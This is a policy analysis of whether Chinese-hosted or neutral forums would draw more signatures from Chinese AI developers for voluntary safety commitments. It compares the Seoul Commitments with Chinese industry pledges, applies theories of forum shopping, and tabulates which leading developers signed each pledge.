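# Chinese-hosted and neutral forums for AI safety commitments

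## What AI safety commitments are, and where Chinese developers could make them

An AI safety commitment is a company's public, voluntary promise about how it will test, secure, disclose or limit its AI models. Since 2023, governments and industry bodies have collected these promises from frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Some researchers and policymakers think Chinese developers will sign more readily if a Chinese or neutral body collects the promises than if the United States or Britain does.

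In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, but only one, the start-up Zhipu AI, was Chinese. Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies signed similar commitments at home, the AI Safety Commitments of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found the wording of the two texts so close, and in places identical, that he thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. He also reports that the organisers of the Seoul Commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit.

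Singer argues that companies that stayed off the British and Korean list signed at home because, in Chinese politics, a governance idea keeps its legitimacy only if people can trace it to Chinese roots. He adds that Beijing often launches a domestic version of an international effort shortly before joining the effort itself. This fits the claim that the host made the difference, but the two signings differed in other ways too. The Chinese one came seven months later, its text put less weight on limits that a company must not cross, and a Chinese ministry backed it. The Seoul list also grew without a change of host when the British government added several more Chinese companies, including MiniMax, in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Crediting the host therefore requires separating its effect from those of timing, wording and domestic pressure.

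### What the signatories promise

The Seoul Commitments are the natural template, since the Chinese pledge borrows from them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which is a page or two long. Signatories promise to assess the risks of a model before they release it and, where appropriate, before and during training. They promise red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find out what harm it can do. They also promise to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, from hackers and their own insiders, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

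Companies promise to report what their models can and cannot do, and to publish a safety framework, which names the risks they test for and the steps they will take when a model reaches a given level of risk. They may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* identified this exception as a limit on the whole promise of transparency, though companies are still supposed to share the details with governments or other trusted parties.

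The most demanding part concerns red lines, which are levels of risk or capability beyond which a developer promises not to develop or deploy a model. Under the Seoul Commitments, each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk and agrees "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot bring the risk back below them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies turn this into "if-then" rules. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer tightens security, restricts deployment and monitors use in real time. Under Meta's framework, as the report summarises it, the company withholds a model at "high" risk and stops development at "critical" risk.

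Under the Seoul text, companies should set their thresholds with input from their "home governments" as appropriate, meaning the government of the country where each company has its headquarters. For Zhipu, that is the Chinese government. On paper, then, a Chinese company that signed in Seoul gave the British government no authority over its models. If British or American sponsorship puts Chinese companies off, the reason must be something other than the legal terms.

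None of these commitments are enforceable. Singer defends voluntary commitments as a minimum that industry can agree on while governments are still arguing, not as a replacement for regulation. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the Seoul Commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

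### Why Chinese developers matter to a pledge

Singer argued of the first Seoul list that a pledge is much less useful without one of the two most important countries in frontier AI. A red line applies only to the companies that adopt it. Suppose that every American developer held back a model because it could help someone build a pathogen, and a Chinese developer then released one just as capable. The American companies would have lost business and only delayed the danger a little. Expecting this, they would have less reason to hold back.

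Open release makes the problem worse. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the weights, alter them and run them on their own machines. A developer can't recall a model once people have copied it. Bengio and colleagues also find fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard such models.

The companies in question are few. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, toured the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and found chip makers labelling their machines as ready for the leading Chinese models, those of five developers:

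- DeepSeek, which drew worldwide attention in January 2025 and is now partly state-owned
- Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models
- Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, which makes Qwen
- MiniMax, a start-up with backing from Alibaba and Tencent

Tencent and Baidu, two older internet companies, also build large models, and so does the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which tests other developers' models as well. Graylin recalls more than 100 models on the conference floor a year earlier, and says the number has since fallen dramatically. This makes a pledge easier to organise, because a handful of signatures would now cover most frontier AI development in China.

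Two estimates suggest that these companies are months behind the best American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier scores at the proprietary frontier. On December 3, 2026, he put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index of capability, found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

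Comparisons of scores make the gap look smaller still. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis when it came out in October 2026, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Stanford University's AI Index had already called the gap "effectively closed" in the spring, with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). For a safety commitment, the lag in time is more useful because it shows roughly how long the world has between an American developer reaching a dangerous capability and a Chinese one doing so. The estimated lag is a matter of months, so a pledge without Chinese developers could provide some time to prepare, but not much.

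### The Chinese bodies behind a signature

A Chinese developer considering a safety pledge has to think about two parts of its government, one that promotes the industry and another that can keep a product off the market.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the ministry. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI, says CAICT has a central role in national standards, safety evaluations and corporate safety commitments. CAICT runs the safety work of the AIIA, the industry consortium that gathered the 17 signatures. The two are not clearly separate. Singer calls the AIIA a consortium under the ministry's guidance, while AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* treats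 it as part of CAICT.

That closeness gives a company more reason to sign. Singer recounts that in 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials drew up recommendations and an industry "self-discipline" pledge, which became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs with the AIIA may therefore get an early look at the law, and perhaps some say in it. It also pleases a ministry. No foreign summit can offer a Chinese company either benefit, whatever its text says. The comparison between Seoul and the AIIA is therefore partly between two hosts, but also between a foreign invitation and a domestic one with official weight behind it.

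The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has stronger powers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the CAC's filing and registration system is the main regulatory process generative AI services must go through. The CAC also requires security assessments from developers of large language models. These are legal duties, and a company can meet all of them without promising anything about red lines.

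It can do so partly because of what officials mean by safety. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that in practice it means security and control of information, specifically whether a model's output complies with state content rules. He says the labs follow these rules, already find them burdensome, and do not treat safety as a separate research priority. In the same collection, Triolo writes that the thinking began to shift in 2026, with more attention to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. His view is supported by an earlier framework, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. The framework is not binding, but it covers both the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI.

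According to the Asia Society, no agency in China or the United States yet has both expertise in testing frontier models and authority over them. A foreign host looking for a counterpart in Beijing can therefore find a body with technical expertise or one with power, but not one with both.

### Four kinds of host

A forum here is the body or event through which people draft, announce and follow up a commitment, and its host is whoever convenes it. Possible hosts fall into four kinds.

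The US- or UK-led forums include the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the Seoul summit. Seoul belongs in this group because Britain co-hosted it with South Korea, which is an American treaty ally.

Chinese hosts range from the AIIA, a domestic industry body, to the World AI Conference (WAIC), which President Xi Jinping opened in person in 2026. Two newer bodies focus on international engagement: the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing Chinese institutions, and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded by treaty in July 2026.

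China and the United States both belong to the United Nations, and neither runs it. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. According to the Asia Society, China prefers to conduct its AI diplomacy through the UN and bodies that China leads.

The last kind includes third countries and scientific groups. France hosted a summit in February 2025, and India was the host for 2026. Scientists from several countries drew up the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety.

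A neutral forum is convened by neither China nor the United States and its close allies, and both sides accept it as fair, so "neutral" is a stricter term than "third-country". France is a doubtful case because it belongs to NATO. The *International AI Safety Report* is even harder to classify. Britain's AI Security Institute supplies much of its secretariat and the British Crown owns the copyright, but China has a nominee on its advisory panel, and two Tsinghua University professors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are among its senior advisers. British sponsorship evidently does not keep Chinese participants away when the task is to assess evidence rather than make commitments.

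### Governments, companies and scientists

Discussions of whether "China" has signed something often run together three different acts.

A government can make a safety commitment by endorsing a declaration, as China's did at Bletchley Park, where all 28 governments present signed a non-binding text on cooperation over AI risks. Six months later, China was missing from both of the main government texts at Seoul. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the European Union as supporting the leaders' declaration, and the law firm Freshfields counted 27 countries and the EU supporting the ministers' statement. Britain was a host both times, so its involvement alone cannot explain why China signed only at Bletchley.

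A company can sign a pledge without waiting for its government. Zhipu joined the Seoul Commitments even though China did not endorse the government texts from the same summit. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, supplied a quotation for the British press release.

Scientists can sign statements, as Yao and Zhang have done with red-line statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. In 2024, Zhang and Zeng Yi, another prominent Chinese researcher, publicly welcomed the Seoul Commitments. Support from such influential researchers suggests that red lines have respectable advocates in China, but these scientists cannot bind DeepSeek or Alibaba to anything.

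The claim about hosts concerns companies. China's signature at Bletchley is evidence that Chinese officials will sign a text at a British event, which presumably makes it less risky for a Chinese company to do the same. The company still makes its own decision, and has to consider its customers, its foreign suppliers and a ministry.

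## How the host of a commitment affects a firm's decision to sign

A developer has reason to sign a safety commitment if it expects to gain more than it loses. Call the gain B. It might include goodwill from officials, trust from customers or some influence over later regulation. Against it stand C, the cost of the promised measures, such as testing staff and delayed releases; R, the political risk that comes with the host; and L, the loss the firm expects if it keeps its promises and its rivals don't. The firm signs when

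B > C + R + L

R covers anything from criticism at home for taking orders from Washington to trouble with a ministry. If Beijing forbids a company to sign, R is large enough to outweigh every other factor in its decision.

The table applies the condition to one imaginary developer. All the numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Offer to the developer | B | C | R | L | Gain minus costs | Decision |
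|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led host, original text | 10 | 4 | 5 | 2 | −1 | Refuses |
| Chinese host, original text | 10 | 4 | 1 | 2 | +3 | Signs |
| US-led host, weaker text | 10 | 2 | 5 | 2 | +1 | Signs |
| US-led host, original text, Chinese ministry in favour | 13 | 4 | 5 | 2 | +2 | Signs |

The commitment has the same text in the top two rows. The developer refuses it from a US-led host because the costs total 11 against a gain of 10, but accepts it from a Chinese host because lower political risk reduces the costs to 7. People who favour Chinese or neutral forums have this case in mind.

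The host changes the decision only for some firms. With these costs, a developer signs under the Chinese host if B is above 7 and under the US-led host if B is above 11. A developer that stands to gain 15 signs under either host, and one that stands to gain 5 signs under neither. If few companies fall between the two thresholds, even a host that carries a lot of political risk can change few decisions. Changing the host can also raise another cost. If American companies stay out of the Chinese forum and L rises from 2 to 6 as a result, the total cost returns to 11 and a developer between those thresholds refuses again.

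In the bottom two rows, the host stays the same but the developer signs, in one case because the text is weaker and in the other because a Chinese ministry rewards companies for signing. The AIIA Commitments combined both changes with a Chinese host, so nobody can tell from the signatures alone which of the three mattered.

### How a host could change the political risk

A host could put a company off for several reasons, and each would call for a different remedy.

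A firm's own government may not allow it to sign. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* (2026), Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the US National Security Council, points out that Chinese labs want to buy Nvidia chips but Chinese regulators stop them for fear of giving foreigners leverage. A government that blocks its labs from buying something as valuable as chips could easily stop them from signing a foreign pledge, which is worth much less to them.

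If the obstacle is Beijing's permission, a developer that has turned down a foreign invitation should accept the same text from the same host once Beijing signals approval. Companies signing without such a signal, or staying away after receiving one, would count against this explanation. Zhipu's signature at Seoul rules out a blanket ban, though Zhipu may have sought permission privately. Beijing's position can also change while the foreign counterpart stays the same. Gewirtz recalls that when Biden officials proposed AI safety as a topic for the two presidents, Beijing at first gave them "the cold shoulder", partly out of anger at export controls. It later agreed, having decided that the subject carried little downside.

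Even when a company is allowed to sign, it may not want to look as if it is obeying a rival power, since its customers, staff and local officials can all read the list of signatories. The clearest sign of this concern would be a Chinese developer adopting the measures in a foreign pledge without signing it, or signing as soon as the organisers added a Chinese co-host without changing the wording. A developer that refused the co-hosted version too probably had another reason. Organisers can reduce embarrassment by designing the pledge carefully, but they can do little about a government ban on signing.

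Some companies may object to a text because they had no part in writing it. The organisers at Seoul approached Chinese companies, but an invitation to sign does not necessarily include a chance to help draft the text. Suppose an organiser sent an early draft to some Chinese developers and only the final version to others. If drafting matters, the developers who commented on the draft should sign more often, whoever the host is. If Chinese developers readily signed Chinese-hosted texts that officials had written without them, exclusion from drafting would not explain any reluctance to sign texts hosted elsewhere.

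Language and access could also explain some absences. A meeting in Beijing takes place in Chinese, among officials whom a Chinese company's policy staff already know. For a foreign summit, somebody has to get a visa and work out what an English text commits the company to. In the same ChinaTalk conversation, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says Chinese labs face so many compliance duties at home that they do far less voluntary testing for frontier risks than American labs. The staff who handle those duties may also have little time for foreign pledges. An organiser could test whether language and access matter by providing a good translation and a contact in Beijing, and seeing whether more companies sign. These barriers can't fully explain the absences at Seoul, because the organisers did make contact. They also seem unlikely to stop Alibaba or Tencent, which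 have lawyers and foreign offices.

Companies may also worry about how the host will interpret the commitment later. Since companies set their own risk thresholds under the Seoul text, someone will eventually have to judge whether a threshold was reasonable. A Chinese developer might expect British or American reviewers to be harder on it than on OpenAI. If so, it would probably bargain over who conducts the reviews, and sign once both sides have a say in the choice. It would probably also worry less about a one-off pledge with no follow-up, since there would be no reviewer to interpret it unfairly. If it refused to sign even that, the refusal would point to one of the other explanations.

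### Theories of overlapping forums

Political scientists have studied forum choice mainly in trade and environmental politics, where governments make most of the choices. Their theories need some adjustment for companies but give more definite predictions than the general idea that people prefer a friendly host.

Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, examined forum shopping, in which a government chooses where to file a complaint that both the World Trade Organization (WTO) and a regional trade agreement could hear. Busch argues that governments consider the precedent a ruling would set as well as the ruling they expect. A WTO ruling affects all of a country's trade relations, while a regional one affects only some of them, and a precedent that helps a government win one case may later help others sue it. Some governments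 therefore choose the narrower forum, and others don't file at all.

A developer could reason in the same way. If it sells mostly in China, it may prefer the AIIA, where an interpretation by CAICT affects only Chinese companies, but if it wants foreign customers, it has more reason to accept a forum whose judgement they trust. Busch's argument therefore implies that Chinese developers with more business abroad should be more willing to sign foreign-hosted pledges, a pattern that a general dislike of Western hosts would not produce.

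In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, Raustiala and Victor (2004) found at least five overlapping sets of international rules on who owns seeds and plant genes, with no agreed order of precedence. They call this a regime complex. Developing countries dominated the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which was open to every state, and used it to declare all plant genetic resources the common heritage of mankind. The United States took its demand for stronger patents to the trade talks, where it could offer access to its market in return.

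The UN biodiversity convention and the WTO had broadly the same members, but their rules partly undercut each other because environment ministries dominated one and trade ministries the other. The choice of forum similarly affects which Chinese institutions take part in talks on AI safety. An industry forum brings in MIIT and CAICT, while a diplomatic one brings in the Foreign Ministry, and these institutions may want different things from a safety pledge. A position China takes in one forum may therefore not hold in another.

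Raustiala and Victor also found that negotiators with a public deadline tended to agree on broad wording and postpone the disputes. Summits have such a deadline. The vaguer the resulting text, the more depends on whoever interprets it, so a company that distrusts the host should be especially wary of a vague promise from it. A more precise text might put some companies off because of the cost of complying, but would give the host less room to interpret it against them.

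In *Contested multilateralism*, Morse and Keohane (2014) describe how coalitions unhappy with an existing institution combine complaints from within, threats to leave and the use of alternative institutions. These coalitions can move an issue to an existing body that suits them better, or they can found a new one ("competitive regime creation"). China's preference for handling AI through the UN looks like the first strategy, and its founding of WAICO looks like the second. On this theory, Chinese developers and officials could use a Chinese pledge to bargain for more say in the next international text, which they might then sign.

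Singer offers a less confrontational reading, noting that China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley declaration and that Beijing describes the two as complementary. If the Chinese version is a challenge, we would expect its sponsors to try to draw others away from the foreign text, whereas if it is preparation for joining, Chinese companies should start signing the foreign text.

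### Whether a choice of forums lowers standards

Forum shopping is a risk to safety because hosts want signatures, and the easiest way to get more of them is to require less of the firms that sign.

This could affect even companies that would have signed the stricter text. Suppose another developer resembles the one in the table but has a gain of 12. It would sign the original text from the US-led host, for a net gain of 1. Then a Chinese host offers it the weaker text, at a total cost of only 5. If one signature earns most of the available goodwill, the developer would sign the weaker text instead and no longer make the promise about red lines.

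The danger is smaller if companies sign in both places, as Zhipu did. It is also smaller if customers and officials can tell a strict pledge from a loose one, because the strict pledge should then earn more goodwill, which gives a company a reason to choose it.

Blocs appear to be competing for governments by promising light regulation. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries signed a declaration in June 2026 that commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. In August, ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reported that the State Department had prepared a letter to the 35 signatories of a June "AI Opportunity Statement", apparently the same text. Washington wanted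 them to choose between its coalition and Beijing's. But competition with China may not explain the light regulation, since the Trump administration already disliked strict AI rules. Gewirtz recalls that senior officials at first openly mocked the idea of AI safety.

The history of rules on plant genes also offers some hope that rival texts can eventually lead to a better one. Governments sometimes wrote incompatible rules on purpose to force a renegotiation, a tactic that Raustiala and Victor call "strategic inconsistency". They then negotiated over the conflicts between the forums and in 2002 agreed on a treaty with a shared pool of 35 food crops and 29 feed crops. That took about a decade, which would be too slow for an agreed red line on AI.

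### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a Pax Silica meeting. The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories, which did not include China, agreed that economic security is fundamental to national security and adopted a common framework for identifying and protecting the technology and infrastructure that AI depends on. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes Pax Silica as a coalition of trusted partners meant to compete with China over AI supply chains.

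Chinese officials and state media treated the San Francisco Declaration as exclusionary. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*, Mao called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to "exclusive groupings". *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, discussed supply chains and then argued that taking part in AI governance should not become "a privilege granted by a handful of countries". An article the next day, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, called the group an "exclusive small circle".

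China's reaction to the declaration is poor evidence that the host itself matters. The declaration is not a safety commitment, and nobody asked Chinese companies to sign it. China would presumably have objected to a coalition against its supply chains even if Switzerland had convened it.

The newspaper did not distinguish between a pact about chips and the governance of AI in general, which suggests how a host can acquire a reputation that follows it into other work. Britain and South Korea, the hosts at Seoul, both signed in San Francisco, and a Chinese developer that either of them asks to sign a safety pledge will know this. The same is true of India and Singapore, which might otherwise look like neutral hosts. IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) had already warned in August that the rivalry could create parallel digital worlds, one anchored in Washington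 and the other in Beijing.

The official response was milder than the newspaper's, and fairly routine. Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026) shows another ministry spokesperson using the same phrase in September about an American pilot project in Panama, which would verify the origin of cargo for AI infrastructure. When a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao whether the San Francisco pact would affect the coming meeting between the Chinese and American presidents, she replied only that the two sides were in communication. Beijing was willing to condemn an American grouping while preparing for that meeting, so the political risk of signing probably depends on the particular forum and its purpose, not just on the country that runs it.

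### State approval and weaker terms as rival explanations

The host may matter only as a sign of the Chinese government's approval. Singer thinks the industry ministry's backing gave the AIIA Commitments particular weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities closely. On this view, a British forum with Beijing's open support would attract many more signatures than a Chinese forum without a ministry behind it. An organiser would then do better to persuade officials in Beijing than to move the meeting.

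The two explanations overlap, however. Beijing may approve a pledge more readily if a Chinese body hosts it, in which case changing the host does help, by making government approval more likely. The rival explanation refutes the original claim only if Beijing would have approved the foreign-hosted version just as readily.

The terms of a commitment are at least as plausible an explanation as its host for a firm's decision not to sign. Singer suggests that the Chinese government may have found red lines too restrictive at a time when it wanted to show support for AI, after a crackdown on technology companies during the COVID years. That objection would apply whether the commitment was hosted in Shanghai or Seoul. Sheehan's point about testing is also relevant. If Chinese labs do much less testing for frontier risks than American ones, they would have to add more testing to keep the same promise.

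Comparisons between forums are likely to mislead because forums handle different kinds of cases. Davis (2009), in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, argues that the hardest trade disputes end up at the WTO while governments settle easier ones elsewhere. Comparing raw settlement rates would therefore underrate the WTO. Similarly, if foreign summits ask companies to commit to red lines and Chinese bodies ask for general good practice, the Chinese bodies will collect more signatures from Chinese companies even if no company cares who the host is.

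The cleanest test of the host's effect would be for a Chinese host and a Western one to offer identical wording at the same time, with Beijing openly willing to let companies sign either, but nobody is likely to arrange that. A more realistic test would be a Chinese-hosted pledge with red lines as demanding as those in the Seoul text. If developers that had turned down the Seoul Commitments signed it, weaker terms could not explain the difference, though state approval still might. To separate the effect of approval from that of the host, researchers would need to see whether those developers signed a foreign pledge that Beijing had publicly endorsed.

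## Which commitments Chinese developers have signed

Since May 2024, Chinese companies have signed at least five pledges on AI safety or on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Britain and South Korea hosted one, and Chinese bodies hosted the other four. A sixth text, the CnAISDA Framework, was published in the name of a network of institutions, without a list of companies.

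| Date | Pledge | Host | Chinese signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul Commitments | Britain and South Korea | 1: Zhipu | Severe risks from frontier models |
| December 2024 | AIIA Commitments | AIIA | 17 companies | Safety and security of models, data and infrastructure |
| February 2025 | Seoul Commitments (additions) | Britain and South Korea | 2: MiniMax and 01.AI | As in May 2024 |
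| July 2025 | CnAISDA Framework | CnAISDA, at WAIC | No companies listed | As in the AIIA Commitments, with more on misuse and international cooperation |
| February 2026 | Agent safety commitments | AIIA | 13 companies | Safety of AI agents |
| July 2026 | Agent data pact | China Internet Association | 31 companies | Personal information that agents handle |
| November 2026 | Wuzhen convention on agents | CAICT and the China Federation of Internet Societies | 20 founding organisations, including CAICT | Connecting agents, with a clause on safety |

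None of these hosts was neutral, so the signatures bear only on the part of the claim that concerns Chinese hosts.

### The Seoul and AIIA lists

Zhipu was the only Chinese company on the list the UK government announced on 21 May 2024. Singer reported that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, but doesn't name the companies or say how much notice they had.

On 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit began in Paris, Britain added four companies to the list: Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic AI, and the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI. MLex (2025) describes 01.AI as a specialist in open-source language models, founded by Kai-Fu Lee, a former executive at Google and Microsoft. Chinese companies went from one of 16 signatories to three of 20. The UK government's page for the commitments shows no later additions.

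Between those two dates, the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) collected 17 signatures for its own pledge. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists all the signatories, though the English translation renders some registered names literally. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu". ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu also signed.

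Several of the 17 signatories are not frontier developers in the usual sense. China Mobile runs a telephone network, 360 sells security software, and Megvii is best known for facial recognition. Comparing 17 signatures in China with one in Seoul therefore overstates the gap for the companies whose models matter most.

The AIIA's list is headed "the first companies to sign", which suggests that the alliance expected more. If others have joined, it has not been widely reported. In a February 2026 article on the second *International AI Safety Report*, China Daily still gave the number of signatories as 17.

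All three Chinese companies on the Seoul list also signed the AIIA Commitments, but the other 14 of the 17 AIIA signatories never joined the Seoul list. Zhipu joined the Seoul list seven months before it signed the AIIA Commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the AIIA Commitments first and joined the Seoul list about two months later. In late January 2025, Singer suggested that the AIIA signing could lead more Chinese companies to join the Seoul Commitments in Paris. MiniMax and 01.AI did so ten days later, and as far as the British list shows, no other Chinese company has joined since.

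### DeepSeek and the July 2025 framework

At WAIC on 26 July 2025, CnAISDA restated the AIIA Commitments under its own name. In AI Frontiers, Elmgren, Singer and Guest treated this as a second round of commitments and called DeepSeek "conspicuously absent" from it. If DeepSeek had turned down this Chinese-hosted text seven months after signing a very similar one, a Chinese host would not have been enough to get the country's best-known developer to sign.

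A reply to the article disputed its premise. According to the reply, companies had not signed the July document because it was only a plan for follow-up work.

Yu Xiaohui, president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA, presented CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025) with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions, according to CAICT's account of the launch, which accompanies the bilingual text. The preamble attributes the text to "members" of CnAISDA, but no list of companies follows, and Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek are not named.

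The reply's description of the framework as a work plan is less convincing. Most of the framework's seven promises are things only a company could do, such as testing a model before releasing it or encrypting its users' data. CAICT also says it will work with the "signatory firms" to put the framework into practice through disclosure and testing. It may mean the 17 companies that signed in December 2024, or companies that had agreed to the new text but whose names it did not publish.

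Elmgren, Singer and Guest may have known of a list of signatories. Without one, the absence of DeepSeek's name is not evidence that it refused to sign, and the CnAISDA Framework does not add to the count of company signatures.

### The agent pledges of 2026

In 2026 Chinese industry bodies shifted their focus from models to agents, starting with the AIIA. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #26* reports that 13 Chinese companies signed the alliance's agent safety commitments in early February, but doesn't name them.

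They may have signed at the AIIA's plenary meeting in Beijing on 3 February. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, doesn't mention the commitments. It does report that Yu named stronger industry self-discipline as one of the alliance's five priorities for the year, and that an MIIT official asked for much the same thing.

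The pledge came the same week that public alarm over agents began. On 5 February, MIIT warned through its vulnerability database of security risks in OpenClaw, an agent that was spreading quickly in China, and other agencies followed in March. Concordia AI says the AIIA was already working on agent safety before OpenClaw became popular, so the pledge was probably not a reaction to the alarm.

The next pledge was a pact on how agents collect, process and use personal information, which the China Internet Association released on 13 July. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) names Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcano Engine among the 31 first signatories. Officials from MIIT and the market regulator attended the launch, and CAICT's chief engineer explained the text, according to 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026). Because the pact would not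 stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model, it is useful here mainly for showing which companies sign when a Chinese industry body asks.

WAIC opened in Shanghai four days later. No new company safety pledge seems to have come out of it, although the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended.

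The closest thing to a pledge was an initiative from the CAC and other organisations on "mutual trust, interconnection and interoperability" among AI agents. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) describes it as a non-binding invitation to governments, companies and researchers to develop common standards and safeguards.

The most recent pledge came on 4 November from a forum on the same three aims at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, eastern China. CAICT led the 20 founding organisations, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) names 18 of them, including Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance's Douyin. The phone makers Honor, OPPO and Xiaomi also joined, as did several security companies.

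每日经济新闻's *华为、阿里等20家单位：共同抵制利用智能体实施算法压榨、黑灰产等行为* (2026) also names Volcano Engine, which may be a separate founder or ByteDance listed under another name. That leaves one or two founders unidentified. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are not among those named, though the founders have invited others to take part.

One of the convention's eight measures covers safety. 崔 (2026) reports in *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* that it commits the founders to assessing risks in advance, monitoring agents in operation and building circuit breakers that trip when an agent behaves abnormally. They also promise to share information about risks and to guard against agents that exceed their permissions, leak private data or get out of control. Much of the rest is industrial policy, such as making agents from different companies work together and bringing them into existing production systems.

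The founders were also carrying out an official assignment. 快科技 presents the convention as implementing a policy document on agents that called for more industry self-discipline. Companies selling agents had good reason to take part, whatever they thought about safety.

### How many leading developers signed

This section uses the same eight developers for every host so that the comparison is fair. The chip makers at WAIC 2026 advertised support for models from five of them (Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu). The other three are Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent. The list excludes the Shanghai AI Laboratory because it helped launch the CnAISDA Framework and is therefore partly a host.

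| Developer | Seoul Commitments | AIIA Commitments | Agent data pact | Wuzhen convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baidu | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ByteDance | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| MiniMax | Yes | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Moonshot | No | No | Not named | Not named |
| Tencent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhipu | Yes | Yes | Not named | Not named |
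| **Share** | 2 ÷ 8 = 25% | 7 ÷ 8 = 87.5% | At least 4 ÷ 8 = 50% | At least 4 ÷ 8 = 50% |

Seven of the eight developers also signed at least one Chinese-hosted pledge, because all those that signed the later pledges had already signed the AIIA Commitments. Five of the seven (Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent) did not sign in Seoul, a difference of 62.5 percentage points between the hosts. No company on the list signed only in Seoul.

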